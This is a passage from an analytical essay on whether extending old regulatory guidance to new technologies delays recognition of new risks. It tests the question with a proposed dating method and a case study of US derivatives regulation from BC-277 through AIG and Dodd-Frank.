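Others think the FDA's mistake was to regulate too much software. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, has argued that its 2022 guidance covered tools that Congress meant to leave unregulated. *Some Remarks about Medical Devices*, published on a website critical of the FDA, describes a developer who made a software tool for radiation departments. According to a physicist at the Cleveland Clinic, the FDA eventually wanted the developer to test it on every possible PC and Macintosh configuration, so he stopped making it. Departments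 went back to a method that produced more errors.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) has broader evidence. It compares types of medical device for which the FDA loosened its requirements with types for which it did not, and finds that deregulation significantly increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, with small and inexperienced firms gaining most. *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology* (Huddleston, 2019) likewise credits informal policymaking with helping technologies that outdated rules might have derailed, though it notes concerns about abuse. Rogers's result seriously challenges the assumption that firmer regulation would have given patients better software. It is weaker evidence on whether the FDA was slow to see what was different about software, since an agency can also loosen the wrong requirements.

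The two complaints about the FDA are compatible. Categories designed for physical equipment can lead to too much regulation of harmless programs and too little of software that controls a radiation beam, and a critic who looks at only one kind of product will see only one kind of error. The record supports the claim that old categories can mislead an agency for decades, but not the claim that they always make it too lenient.

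### Expiry dates for guidance

Cortez thinks agencies should still use informal guidance, but only briefly and as a step towards binding law, and should be less timid about making rules early. An agency that fears making a mistake can put a time limit on its measure or try a different way of enforcing it. An expiry date would force officials to explain why guidance still fits, which could overcome the difficulty Ford describes of justifying action after earlier inaction.

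Agencies can often put expiry dates in their rules without new legislation. Brookings' *Moving to Regulatory Standard Time for Rapidly Developing Technology* argues that the FCC has full authority to do so. It cites the rules that gave satellite companies and others access to cable companies' programmes. Congress had set a date for a ban on exclusive contracts to lapse unless the FCC extended it. The FCC extended the ban twice, then let it end in 2012 and began judging cases individually. The deadline led officials to reconsider the ban each time, though the ban still lasted ten years beyond its original date.

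*Advancing digital health*, by Kadakia, Patel and Shah, describes how the FDA issued temporary guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic that made it easier to offer remote patient monitoring and digital treatments for psychiatric disorders. The agency had tied this guidance to the public health emergency, so it had to decide which policies to drop and which to continue when the emergency ended in May 2023. This was an unusually favourable test of time-limited guidance, however, because everyone expects emergency measures to end.

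Reviewing all regulations on a schedule has gone less well. Since 1980, federal law has required agencies to plan reviews every ten years of regulations with a significant economic impact on many small businesses. In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, went further with a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them in time. After lawsuits and delays, the department withdrew the rule before it took effect, saying that the reviews would consume its resources and could harm public health, according to Medtech Insight's *Medicare Agency Further Delays SUNSET*. The final version had in any case exempted device-specific regulations.

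These examples concern different kinds of measures, and none shows that an expiry date made an agency notice a new risk sooner. The guidance on internet banking had no expiry date, yet regulators revised it after criminals found ways around it. Visible losses may prompt a review more reliably than an expiry date. A date could help most where losses are rare or hard to see, but an overworked agency could still renew the document without much thought, or let it lapse without replacing it, as the FDA did in 2005.

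## The view that law and politics set the pace, and how to test all three views

The critics of extension may have cause and effect reversed. Perhaps officials extend old guidance because they lack the authority, money or political support to write a new rule, and would be just as slow without the guidance. The FDA's history with software fits this reading, since the agency concluded in 2022 that the new approach it had been testing would need legislation.

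### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the widening gap between how fast technology and law change the "pacing problem". Legislators often act on a subject only after a disaster or a burst of public attention, and may not return to it for decades. Agencies must do more analysis before adopting a rule than they once did, and companies can then fight the rule in court for years.

The Delaney Clause shows how long such a gap can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon found traces of carcinogens in many ordinary foods. The FDA tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the ban. Congress waited until 1996, and then exempted only pesticide residues. FDA officials had understood the problem for years, so misleading old guidance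 did not cause the delay.

In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, Awrey and Judge (2020) argue that finance has the same difficulty, because markets are fast and complex while rulemaking is slow and highly deliberative. They also think regulators are far too optimistic about how well anyone can understand the financial system, a problem that faster procedures would not fix.

*Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) argues that polarisation in Congress makes old statutes harder to update, so agencies have to apply them to problems that nobody had in mind when Congress passed them. It cites a period of about fifty years in which Congress repeatedly turned down the FCC's requests to modernise the Communications Act. An agency in that position may know exactly what is wrong and still have only the old statute to work with.

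Lack of authority explains less in banking, however. Freeman and Spence's main example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which wrote binding rules on greenhouse gases under a Clean Air Act that Congress had left unchanged for more than twenty years. A determined agency can therefore write new rules under an old law, and bank regulators have very broad powers over banks, so they must often have had another reason for choosing guidance instead. Lack of authority better explains their approach to firms outside their perimeter, such as hedge funds.

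Courts also limit how far an agency can stretch an old law. In *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, Wallach (2013) argued that judges were more sympathetic to new readings where Congress had shown it could not legislate, though he warned that old wording can fit new problems badly. Agencies can now rely less on this sympathy, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that doubts its legal position has more reason to choose guidance, which is harder for companies to challenge in court.

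### The cost of writing a rule

Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, explains why agency leaders might prefer guidance even when they have the authority to write a rule. As many as 109 procedural requirements may apply to a rule, and staff may have to work through thousands of comments. Political appointees stay for eighteen to twenty-four months on average, so an official who starts a rule may not be there to finish it. Guidance takes fewer resources to issue and attracts less attention from Congress and the White House.

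Raso then tested whether agencies use guidance to escape scrutiny. If they did, they might issue more of it when the president and Congress disagreed, because a rule would then be likely to anger one of them. He found little evidence of this in data that agencies had produced under an executive order on guidance. His data cover all guidance, not just guidance on new technology. They also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that agencies issue guidance because they lack the resources to make rules.

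Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* reports on interviews with 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups. He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that officials rarely set out to evade the law. Most of the pressure comes from the way Congress designed the regulatory schemes. For example, a company that needs an agency's approval has good reason to follow the agency's advice even if the agency regards it as optional.

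This gives the critics of extension a partial answer. If firms follow guidance anyway, officials can get much of what they want without a rule and have less reason to spend years writing one. Guidance could then prolong a delay that began for lack of money. US banking officials should now be less tempted to rely on guidance, because the 2026 limits on examiners make it harder to press guidance on banks.

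### Why reform follows a crisis and then fades

Even a well-funded agency needs political support. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a financial crash, an angry public pushes legislators to pass reforms that the industry would normally block. Then public attention moves on, and the industry lobbies to weaken the reforms bit by bit. Coffee draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. A bank, for example, may gain a great deal from a looser rule that few members of the public will hear about.

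The prevention of systemic risk has especially few defenders, and Coffee (2012) calls it "a political orphan" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. He points out that even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because limiting systemic risk can also reduce lending and employment.

Coffee's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US reform law of 2010, in which Congress told regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged bankers to take excessive risks. The regulators drafted rules in 2011 and again by 2016, but had adopted neither when Coffee wrote in 2018. That year Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter requirements from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee noted that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, had been between those two sizes. Silicon Valley Bank was also in that range,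 with about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in 2023, though nobody can be sure that the original requirements would have saved it.

Europe moved more slowly in both directions. Coffee suggests this is because no single party can take control of the European Union, so lobbyists cannot get a repeal by winning over one set of leaders.

Coffee traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, which fits it badly. Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter, in June 1720, before the crash. Coffee himself notes that the South Sea Company supported the Act because it wanted less competition. This looks more like a rival account, summarised in *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), that entrenched interest groups control how Congress writes financial laws. The modern examples fit better, since the crash of 1929,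 the collapse of Enron in 2001 and the crisis of 2008 each led to a major US law within five years.

If Coffee is right, when a binding rule arrives should depend mainly on when a crisis happens, whether or not supervisors had extended their guidance. We should also find cases where officials saw the risk early but were prevented from acting, as when Congress halted an inquiry into derivatives by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1998.

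### Rules written in a hurry

A rule passed soon after a crisis may still be a bad one. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress passes financial laws when it knows least about what went wrong. Legislators feel they must act quickly, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared for other purposes.

One of Romano's examples is a provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, that required auditors to report on companies' internal controls. It proved expensive for smaller companies. Congress had taken it from a 1991 law on banks, and Romano says that nobody analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size and type. Congress, too, had extended an old text to new circumstances, and the mistake was harder to correct because it was in a statute. It took eight years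 to exempt even the smallest firms.

Dodd-Frank ordered agencies to write 400 rules, and by the law's first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that legislators delegate so much partly so they can blame the agencies if something goes wrong.

In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano describes a pattern in which Congress legislates in a crisis, adopts poorly fitting solutions and then finds them hard to revise. Coffee thinks reforms wear away too easily, while Romano thinks bad ones last too long. They also disagree about the provision on auditors. Coffee says officials cut it back quickly, citing the audit regulator's decision to relax its standard in 2006, while Romano counts the years until Congress acted. Both accounts can be true, since a rule can stay on the books after losing much of its force, and the date a rule was adopted does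 not show whether it lasted.

Romano recognises that haste does not fully explain bad rules. International regulators worked on the second Basel accord, which set capital standards for banks, from 1998 to 2004 without the pressure of a banking crisis at home. The Basel standards still encouraged banks to hold mortgages and mortgage securities, the assets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Romano concludes that nobody can predict with much confidence which activities will create systemic risk next.

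Romano would therefore make crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed them. A panel of independent experts would review each law first. Coffee objects that the industry would dominate these reviews. Romano replies that the industry would find hearings in Congress harder to control than an agency's less visible work. Her proposal also implies that a faster response is not always better.

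### Four points of disagreement

**Whether the new risk is a different kind or a mixture of old ones.** A good test is whether managing credit, market and operational risk separately would have prevented the loss. This is better than checking whether the loss fits those categories, because officials can fit almost any part of a loss into them afterwards. If the losses fell on firms that had ignored existing guidance, supporters of extending it have the stronger case. If firms that followed the guidance also failed, the mixture was a new risk in practice.

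Supporters of existing guidance can argue that guidance for single firms also reveals risk between firms, because supervisors see many firms and can add up what they find. Critics think the danger often comes from many firms doing the same sensible thing at once. One test is who noticed the risk building up before the loss, and what information they had. If examiners found it in their ordinary work, existing guidance was probably good enough. If they found it but could not act, law or politics explains the delay better than the guidance does.

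The three views differ on whether extending guidance leads to dedicated rules or replaces them. Supporters expect officials to learn from using guidance, so that any later rule mostly repeats it. Critics expect guidance to remove the pressure for a rule. If law and politics set the pace, guidance should make little difference either way. But Freeman and Spence, who approve of agencies adapting old law, point out that firms adjust to what an agency has done, which changes the options Congress has when it acts. Even if officials first extended guidance because Congress was slow, doing so may make later legislation harder or less likely.

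An agency that extends its guidance to a new technology assumes that it has jurisdiction and knows what kind of product it is dealing with. Officials may dispute both assumptions. Two agencies may claim the same product, or no agency may claim it, and firms will argue for whichever category burdens them least. Supporters of extending guidance would leave agencies and courts to settle this case by case. The worry is that lawyers will spend years arguing over a label while nobody examines the risk. Those who emphasise politics would add that sometimes only a legislature can settle the matter, and that it may not act until after a crisis.

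### The dating method

Evidence on these points is easier to compare if each technology has the same four dates:

1. **Guidance extended:** a supervisor first publishes a document that applies existing guidance to the technology.
2. **Risk recognised:** an official first says that existing risk classes or mandates do not cover the risk. A general warning that the technology is risky does not count.
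3. **First large loss:** a loss is serious enough for officials to investigate it publicly, or for people outside the firm to bear much of it.
4. **Binding rule adopted:** the response, whether it comes from a legislature or an agency.

The recognition lag is the second date minus the first, and the response lag is the fourth date minus the second.

In an invented example, banks begin to offer software that automatically moves customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. In 2001 supervisors announce that their guidance on outside vendors covers it. In 2007 a central bank warns in a report that most of the software ranks banks in the same way, so a small change in interest rates could empty a sound bank within hours, and that no existing risk class covers this. In 2009 a bank fails in this way. In 2012 regulators adopt a rule that limits how fast the software can move money.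 The recognition lag is 2007 − 2001 = 6 years, and the response lag is 2012 − 2007 = 5 years.

Critics of extension would point to the six-year recognition lag. But officials had known about the risk for two years when the bank failed, and they adopted a rule only after the failure, as Coffee would expect. The eleven-year total alone cannot show which view is right, because it would be the same whenever the report came out. If the report had come out in 2001, together with the guidance, the recognition lag would have been zero and the response lag eleven years, and nobody could say that the guidance had hidden the risk. If it had come out in 2010, the lags would have been nine years and two, which would support the critics much better.

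In real cases, officials may recognise a risk before anyone extends guidance. The recognition lag is then negative, and the guidance cannot have delayed recognition. If no binding rule exists yet, the response lag is still growing. A statute may also leave the details to agencies. Congress passed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account, as part of Dodd-Frank in 2010, but the agencies' version took effect only in July 2015. When the dates of the statute and the agencies' rule are far apart, both are worth giving.

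A long recognition lag may also be justified. In the invented example, perhaps so few customers used the software in 2001 that it could not have harmed any bank. Ideally the lag would be measured from when the danger became visible, but people often disagree about when that was.

### Limits of the method

Ford's caution about hindsight applies to warnings as well as disasters. Officials issue many warnings, most of which do not come true, and a historian who starts from a loss will look for the one that did. Counting only statements that explain how the harm would happen reduces this problem but does not remove it.

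The choice of cases also matters. People study derivatives and crypto-assets partly because they went wrong, and have less reason to study a technology that old guidance handled without trouble. Trebbi (2024) raised a similar objection to a test of the claim that financial regulation follows crises. The test used three banking crises between 1915 and 2016, but he counted twelve crises of various kinds in that period and asked why an "Iron Law" should not apply to the rest. A test of the three views should therefore include cases that went fairly well, such as internet banking, where regulators revised their guidance several times without a systemic crisis. With so few cases, an average lag would mean very little.

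Nobody can observe what would have happened without the guidance. If supervisors had stayed silent about the savings software in 2001, public alarm might have produced a rule sooner, or banks might have used the software without controls and failed earlier. The closest substitute is to compare places that made different choices, as the United States and Europe did on cloud computing. But their political systems differ too, and Coffee's account of Dodd-Frank suggests that this alone can change how quickly governments adopt rules and how long those rules last.

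## Derivatives: new risks, or old risks combined?

Derivatives are a good first test of the dating method because US officials argued about them in public for almost twenty years. By 1994 the OCC and Congress's auditors agreed that the types of risk were familiar, but disagreed about whether each firm's own controls could contain those risks once trouble spread from firm to firm.

### How a swap works

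In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum of money that neither hands over. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a floating rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a dealer 6% a year on that amount for five years and to receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 5%, the company pays the dealer the difference, $1 million for the year. If the rate rises to 8%, the dealer pays the company $2 million.

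The $100 million is the notional amount, which sets the size of the payments, but nobody can lose it. If the dealer fails, the company loses only the cost of replacing the swap. With three years left and market rates at 8%, a new dealer would charge about 8% instead of 6%, so the company would pay an extra $2 million a year, or $6 million in total before discounting.

Notional amounts therefore show how fast a market is growing but are a poor measure of the danger. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 14 large US financial firms. GAO (1994) reported that their gross credit exposure on derivatives was $114 billion at the end of 1992, or 1.8% of the notional amount.

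Some derivatives, such as futures, trade on exchanges, where a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and collects deposits from both. Swaps traded "over the counter", meaning a dealer and a customer negotiated the contract privately and each relied on the other to pay. Dealers usually protected themselves with an opposite contract. The dealer in the example might make a second swap with a bank, so that the bank pays the dealer $2 million when the dealer owes the company $2 million. Changes in interest rates then no longer hurt the dealer, but if the bank stops paying, the dealer still owes the company. The second swap replaces market risk with credit risk. The two risks are connected, since the same rise in rates that increases what the bank owes may weaken the bank.

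### The OCC's letters

The OCC first had to decide whether national banks could deal in derivatives. The National Bank Act dates from the 1860s and does not mention swaps, so from the mid-1980s the agency answered banks' questions with interpretive letters on "the business of banking". In *The Quiet Metamorphosis* (2009), Omarova, whose work Ford draws on, sorted these letters by their method of reasoning.

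The OCC's early letters relied on an analogy with ordinary lending. A bank could stand between two customers whose contracts matched perfectly and settled in cash, because taking payments from one customer and making them to another was a traditional banking function. The bank had credit risk but almost no market risk, so it was easy to argue that the risks were similar to those banks already bore. Later the OCC let banks leave individual contracts unmatched and hedge the whole portfolio instead.

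Next, in September 2000, the OCC (2000) allowed national banks to hold the underlying shares to hedge their customers' equity derivatives, as an activity "incidental to the business of banking". A bank needed approval from its chief examiner and had to show that it managed risk as the OCC's guidance on derivatives described, so following the guidance became a condition of the permission. In 2002 the agency confirmed to the Federal Reserve that banks could deal in cash-settled options and forwards on shares, in a letter reprinted in its *Interpretations* (2003). It also approved derivatives on electricity, which let banks take on the price risk of power station owners.

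Omarova argues that by 2008 the OCC had stretched the business of banking to cover dealing in every form of financial risk. According to the abstract, in Legal History Blog's *Omarova on How Derivatives Changed the 'Business of Banking'* (2009), the OCC's letters had the "ironic effect" of prolonging the life of an obsolete statute and possibly impeding the reforms that Congress needed to make. If banks had needed a new law to enter the market, they would have lobbied for one, and Congress would have had to discuss what conditions to attach.

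The argument is plausible, but it assumes that Congress would have attached strict conditions. When Congress legislated on swaps in 2000, it restricted the regulators instead of the dealers. Omarova's claim is stronger as a description of who made the decision. A handful of lawyers at one agency decided, one request at a time, whether the largest US banks could become derivatives dealers. The OCC put its position on derivatives into a regulation only in December 2020. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2020) welcomed the proposed rule partly because it was much shorter than the varying conditions in years of letters.

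### Banking Circular 277

The OCC's earlier guidance to banks on derivatives, Banking Circular 79, covered futures and forward contracts and was last revised in April 1983. On October 27, 1993, the agency replaced it with *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives*, a 26-page document better known as Banking Circular 277 or BC-277.

In the first circular, the OCC limited the maturity of some contracts that banks could sign. Douglas Harris, a senior adviser to the Comptroller, told American Banker that the agency had tried to "step back from" that kind of restriction. It now cared less about which contracts a bank signed than about how the bank managed the risks. In the second circular, BC-277, it therefore asked a bank's directors to approve the bank's derivatives business and set limits on it. It also asked for a unit independent of the traders to measure the risks, test how the portfolio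 would perform in bad markets and have its models validated every year.

BC-277 was a new document, but the OCC organised most of its advice on derivatives under the risk classes it already used for ordinary banking. It also asked banks to apply the new controls, as far as possible, to all their risk-taking.

On May 10, 1994, the OCC responded to banks' many questions with *Questions and Answers for BC-277*. A bank might have wondered why the agency encouraged derivatives while warning that they could threaten the financial system. The OCC replied that derivatives "present the same risks that banks have always managed", but that the risks were often interconnected and so harder to manage. It cited the European currency crisis of September 1992, when a sudden price change could raise market risk, dry up trading and weaken borrowers at the same time.

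The OCC had noticed that old risks could combine into something worse, so it advised each bank to limit "interconnected" positions, meaning positions that would gain or lose value together because the same market factor affected them. This is good advice for a single portfolio, but it does not help a bank find out that several of its rivals hold the same positions or that they all depend on the same dealer.

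The agency's list of risks also defined systemic risk. The agency thought the possibility of systemic disruption had "perhaps increased", because derivatives were growing quickly and shocks could now spread faster across markets. But BC-277 has no section on managing systemic risk and made nobody responsible for it. The OCC believed the best defence was for each participant to manage its own risks well, and Harris told American Banker that he doubted there was any other way.

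BC-277 was guidance, but the OCC wrote about it much as if it were a rule. It told banks to compare their practices with the circular's "requirements" and draw up a plan to correct any "non-compliance". Under the 2021 rules on guidance, an examiner could not criticise a bank on that basis. Even in 1994 the OCC could take enforcement action only by showing that a bank's conduct was unsafe or unsound, and GAO thought this made it slower and harder to correct a bank that ignored the guidance. According to American Banker's *OCC*, Harris later said that a number of national banks' trust departments, which invest money on behalf of others, had not been following the circular. Some had not realised that it applied to them.

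### What GAO added

GAO published its report on May 18, 1994, eight days after the OCC's questions and answers. GAO wrote that derivatives carried the same general types of risk as many other financial activities, but that these risks were harder to measure and manage in derivatives. It differed from the OCC over firms outside the authority of any bank supervisor.

Derivatives with a notional amount of at least $12.1 trillion were outstanding worldwide at the end of 1992. In the United States, 15 dealers handled most over-the-counter business: seven banks, five securities firms and three insurers. They dealt constantly with one another, and for 14 of them, an average of 37% of derivatives obligations were to other members of the group or to foreign dealers. Bowsher (1994), the head of GAO, warned in his testimony *Financial Derivatives* that if any of these large dealers suddenly failed or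 stopped trading, the others and the insured banks could be in danger. In a severe crisis the government would probably have to step in, perhaps at taxpayers' expense.

Securities firms and insurers usually dealt in swaps through separate companies, or affiliates, which had far less supervision than banks. GAO compared the arrangements in April 1994:

| Type of dealer | Federal examinations | Capital requirement | Regular reports |
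|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | At least once a year | Yes | Quarterly |
| Affiliates of securities firms | None | None | Quarterly, since October 1992 |
| Affiliates of insurers | None | None | Only as part of the parent's accounts |

The least supervised dealers were also growing fastest. From 1990 to 1992, derivatives volume rose 100% at insurance firms and 77% at securities firms, compared with 41% at banks. Banks still held about 70% of the US dealers' total. GAO asked Congress to put the insurance and securities firms' affiliates under a federal regulator immediately, and to require federal oversight of the safety and soundness of every major dealer.

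Many people thought GAO was exaggerating. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the dealers' trade body, argued that some of the recommendations would raise costs and make derivatives less available, according to GAO's *Response to the International Swaps and Derivatives Association Position Paper* (1994). Dealers also denied that their affiliates were unregulated. American Banker's *Over-the-counter derivatives* found that securities firms' affiliates had to file some reports but escaped most of the requirements that applied to their parent brokers. Christopher Culp and Robert Mackay argued in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* that year that derivatives dealers already faced substantial oversight and that the proposed legislation was unnecessary.

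Culp and Mackay had a reasonable case about banks, which did most of the dealing and had examiners on site, but a much weaker one about insurers. When American Banker asked Harris about insurers having no federal supervisor, he called it "a valid concern", though he believed only two sizable insurers were in the market. The critics could also point out that GAO had no evidence on what would happen in a crisis, since derivatives had not yet caused one. Some regulators thought the links between dealers made the system safer by spreading a shock over more firms and giving each firm more ways to hedge.

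### Losses and voluntary standards

The first large losses appeared at about the same time as the guidance. In late 1993 the US subsidiary of the German company Metallgesellschaft lost so much on oil derivatives that about 120 banks had to join a rescue of around $2 billion. Orange County in California filed for bankruptcy in December 1994 after losing an estimated $1.7 billion on heavily leveraged investments. In February 1995 Barings, a 200-year-old British bank, failed because one employee had lost more than $1 billion on futures and options. He could hide the losses because he both made the trades and recorded them. Barings' internal auditors had pointed this out, but its managers had done nothing.

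GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) found serious weaknesses in risk management and internal controls at every firm it reviewed that had suffered a major loss, as supporters of extending the old guidance had predicted. BC-277 calls for banks to separate trading from record-keeping, and that separation would have stopped the trader at Barings. None of these disasters spread widely.

But the cases also show the limits of single-firm guidance, because a bank can control its own risks by moving them to a customer who does not understand them. Bankers Trust was one of the seven bank dealers, and its securities affiliate sold complicated swaps to Gibson Greetings, a greeting card company. The affiliate gave Gibson valuations that understated Gibson's losses by more than half, and paid a $10 million fine to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures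 Trading Commission (CFTC).

By 1996 supervision of the banks had improved. GAO compared examination reports from 1992 to 1994 and found that examiners had become better at reviewing derivatives, and new rules required banks to hold capital against market risk. Six securities firms formed the Derivatives Policy Group, which agreed on voluntary standards for internal controls in 1995, and five of the firms sent quarterly reports to the SEC and the CFTC.

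Nothing comparable happened at the insurers. GAO described their dealing affiliates as "virtually unregulated", and the insurance regulators of Delaware, New Jersey and New York told GAO that they had changed nothing since 1994. The notional amount of derivatives at the three insurers, one of which was American International Group (AIG), grew from $193 billion in 1990 to $985 billion in 1995.

Congress considered six bills on derivatives in 1994 and passed none. One would have set common standards for capital, accounting and examinations, but GAO told Congress that it left out the affiliates. Four more bills were stuck in committee by mid-1996. GAO eventually closed its main recommendation as not implemented. On its page for *Financial Derivatives* (1994), it explained that the securities firms' voluntary action, without any major market catastrophe, had "replaced the urgency for congressional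 action".

### The CFTC's inquiry and Long-Term Capital Management

In 1993 the CFTC, which supervises futures markets, used a power Congress had given it the year before to exempt most swaps from the requirement to trade on an exchange. In May 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a document in which an agency asks for comments before it proposes anything. She asked whether the exemption still made sense and whether dealers needed rules on matters such as capital and record-keeping.

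The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the SEC objected publicly on the same day. They worried that the release would cast doubt on whether existing swaps were legal, since an illegal futures contract is unenforceable. They were also defending a division of authority between agencies that bank supervisors had protected for years. In a letter about an earlier bill, the OCC had opposed even giving the CFTC power to exempt bank contracts, because this might imply that the CFTC could regulate those contracts. The OCC added that banks were already "subject to substantial regulation".

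The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund in Ford's example, was soon a reason to ask Born's questions. The fund held about $125 billion in securities on less than $5 billion of its investors' money, and derivatives with a notional amount of more than $1 trillion. In August and September 1998 it lost most of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that dozens of firms would sell the same assets at once if the fund collapsed, so it brought the fund's creditors together, and fourteen of them put in $3.6 billion.

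No safety and soundness regulator supervised the fund, but many of the firms that had dealt with it were banks covered by the 1993 guidance. These banks had asked the fund for too little collateral. A group of senior US officials concluded in 1999 that the fund's lenders had not allowed enough for how much it might come to owe them if markets moved. The OCC's questions and answers had told banks to count this potential debt as part of credit risk. Each bank had also judged the fund only on its own dealings with it, and none could see the fund's total positions.

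In October 1998, weeks after the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from adopting new rules on swaps for several months. Born left the next year. The same group of officials then recommended excluding most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority, and Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The act also removed most of the SEC's power over swaps.

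Lockwood (2020), in *From bombs to boons*, attributes this partly to a change in regulators' beliefs. Regulators began to worry about systemic risk in derivatives in the early 1990s, after a speech by E. Gerald Corrigan, the president of the New York Fed. By the end of the decade they saw derivatives mainly as tools for spreading risk efficiently, and trusted the dealers to police themselves. By 2008 the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives had passed $683 trillion.

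The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". This may overstate the Act's role, because the market was already growing quickly, the CFTC had exempted most swaps seven years earlier, and no federal agency had been imposing capital requirements on insurers' affiliates. The Act's main effect was to prevent regulators from changing their approach later.

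### AIG

AIG Financial Products, the insurer's derivatives affiliate, sold credit default swaps. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular bond or loan defaults. The swap works much like insurance, but New York's insurance department decided in 2000 that a swap did not count as insurance if the buyer could collect without having suffered a loss. AIG did not have to set aside the reserves that ordinary policies would have required.

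Bank regulators had already found these products hard to classify. In the 1990s the OCC ruled on banks' use of them case by case, and Harris said the agencies wanted to understand the market, which was "still in its infancy", before writing a rule, according to American Banker's *Risk-Based Derivative Leaves Bank Regulators With Many Questions*. They had sensible reasons for waiting, but the 2000 Act passed before they wrote one.

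According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the notional amount of AIG's credit default swaps grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007. About $79 billion of that covered securities backed largely by mortgages. AIG put up no initial collateral and did not hedge this exposure. Using its model, AIG estimated with 99.85% confidence that the owners of the safest securities would never suffer real losses.

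The model covered only one of AIG's risks. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash if the securities lost market value or rating agencies downgraded AIG, even if no mortgage security defaulted. As house prices fell, buyers demanded cash. The demands weakened AIG, and on September 15, 2008, the rating agencies downgraded it, which triggered further demands. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the next day, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

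Each part of this sequence was a familiar risk, since mortgage defaults are credit risk, falling prices are market risk and a shortage of cash is liquidity risk. AIG had studied credit risk but neglected how it could trigger the other two. BC-277 might well have helped, because its liquidity section covered contracts that let one side demand collateral or end the deal early, and its guidance included limiting interconnected risks. But AIG was not a national bank, so the circular did not apply to it.

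AIG's counterparties are a harder case for supporters of extension. Banks, mainly in Europe, bought more than two-thirds of the $533 billion in protection to reduce the capital they had to hold. Each bank could describe this as prudent, since it was passing a risk to a highly rated insurer. The OCC itself had praised derivatives in BC-277 for moving risks to parties "more willing, or better suited" to take them, but nobody checked how many banks had chosen the same party.

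In 1994 GAO asked regulators to build a central record of how much the major dealers owed one another, and in 1996 it renewed the request for the big banks. Bank regulators replied that examiners could already see this information, that it changed too quickly to be worth collecting at intervals, and that a central record would be unnecessarily expensive. To be of much use, the record would have had to include AIG, which would have required Congress to act.

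### Title VII and the four dates

Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, enacted on July 21, 2010, requires firms to put standard swaps through clearinghouses, which collect deposits from both sides, and to report all swaps to databases that regulators can read. Dealers and other firms with very large positions must register, hold capital and collect collateral, whether they belong to a bank, a broker or an insurer. The Act divides authority over these markets between the CFTC and the SEC. Much of the detail came later, and US bank regulators, for example, did not adopt their rule on collateral for swaps outside clearinghouses until October 2015.

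| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance extended | October 27, 1993 | The OCC issues BC-277 |
| Risk recognised | May 18, 1994 | GAO reports that affiliates of securities firms and insurers are outside federal safety and soundness regulation |
| First large loss | Late 1993 | Metallgesellschaft's US subsidiary; AIG's failure, the first in the gap GAO had described, follows in September 2008 |
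| Binding rule adopted | July 21, 2010 | Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act |

The recognition lag is less than seven months, and the response lag is slightly more than sixteen years.

The first date is much more open to argument than the second. The OCC began approving swaps by letter in the mid-1980s, and counting from then would make the recognition lag eight or nine years. But in those letters the OCC decided whether the law allowed an activity, and it had not yet published general guidance on managing the risks of swaps. Corrigan's 1992 speech also predates GAO's report, but it was a general warning.

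### Which view the case supports

The dates give little support to the claim that using old categories keeps supervisors from seeing new risks. The OCC defined systemic risk and described how risks interact, and GAO identified the unsupervised dealers by type within a year of the circular. In 1996, twelve years before AIG failed, GAO listed it among the 15 major dealers, so officials already had the information they needed to see the gap.

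The critics have a stronger case when they argue that guidance can take the place of a rule. After BC-277 appeared, Harris, an official at the agency that wrote it, told American Banker that legislation might not be necessary if regulators could show they were "on top of these issues". GAO's closing note gives the same reason for the securities firms' voluntary standards. Harris was using the guidance as an argument against a law, though the worst loss came from a firm that the guidance did not cover. This does not prove that the guidance prevented legislation, since Congress failed to pass ten bills for many reasons, and the industry opposed most of them.

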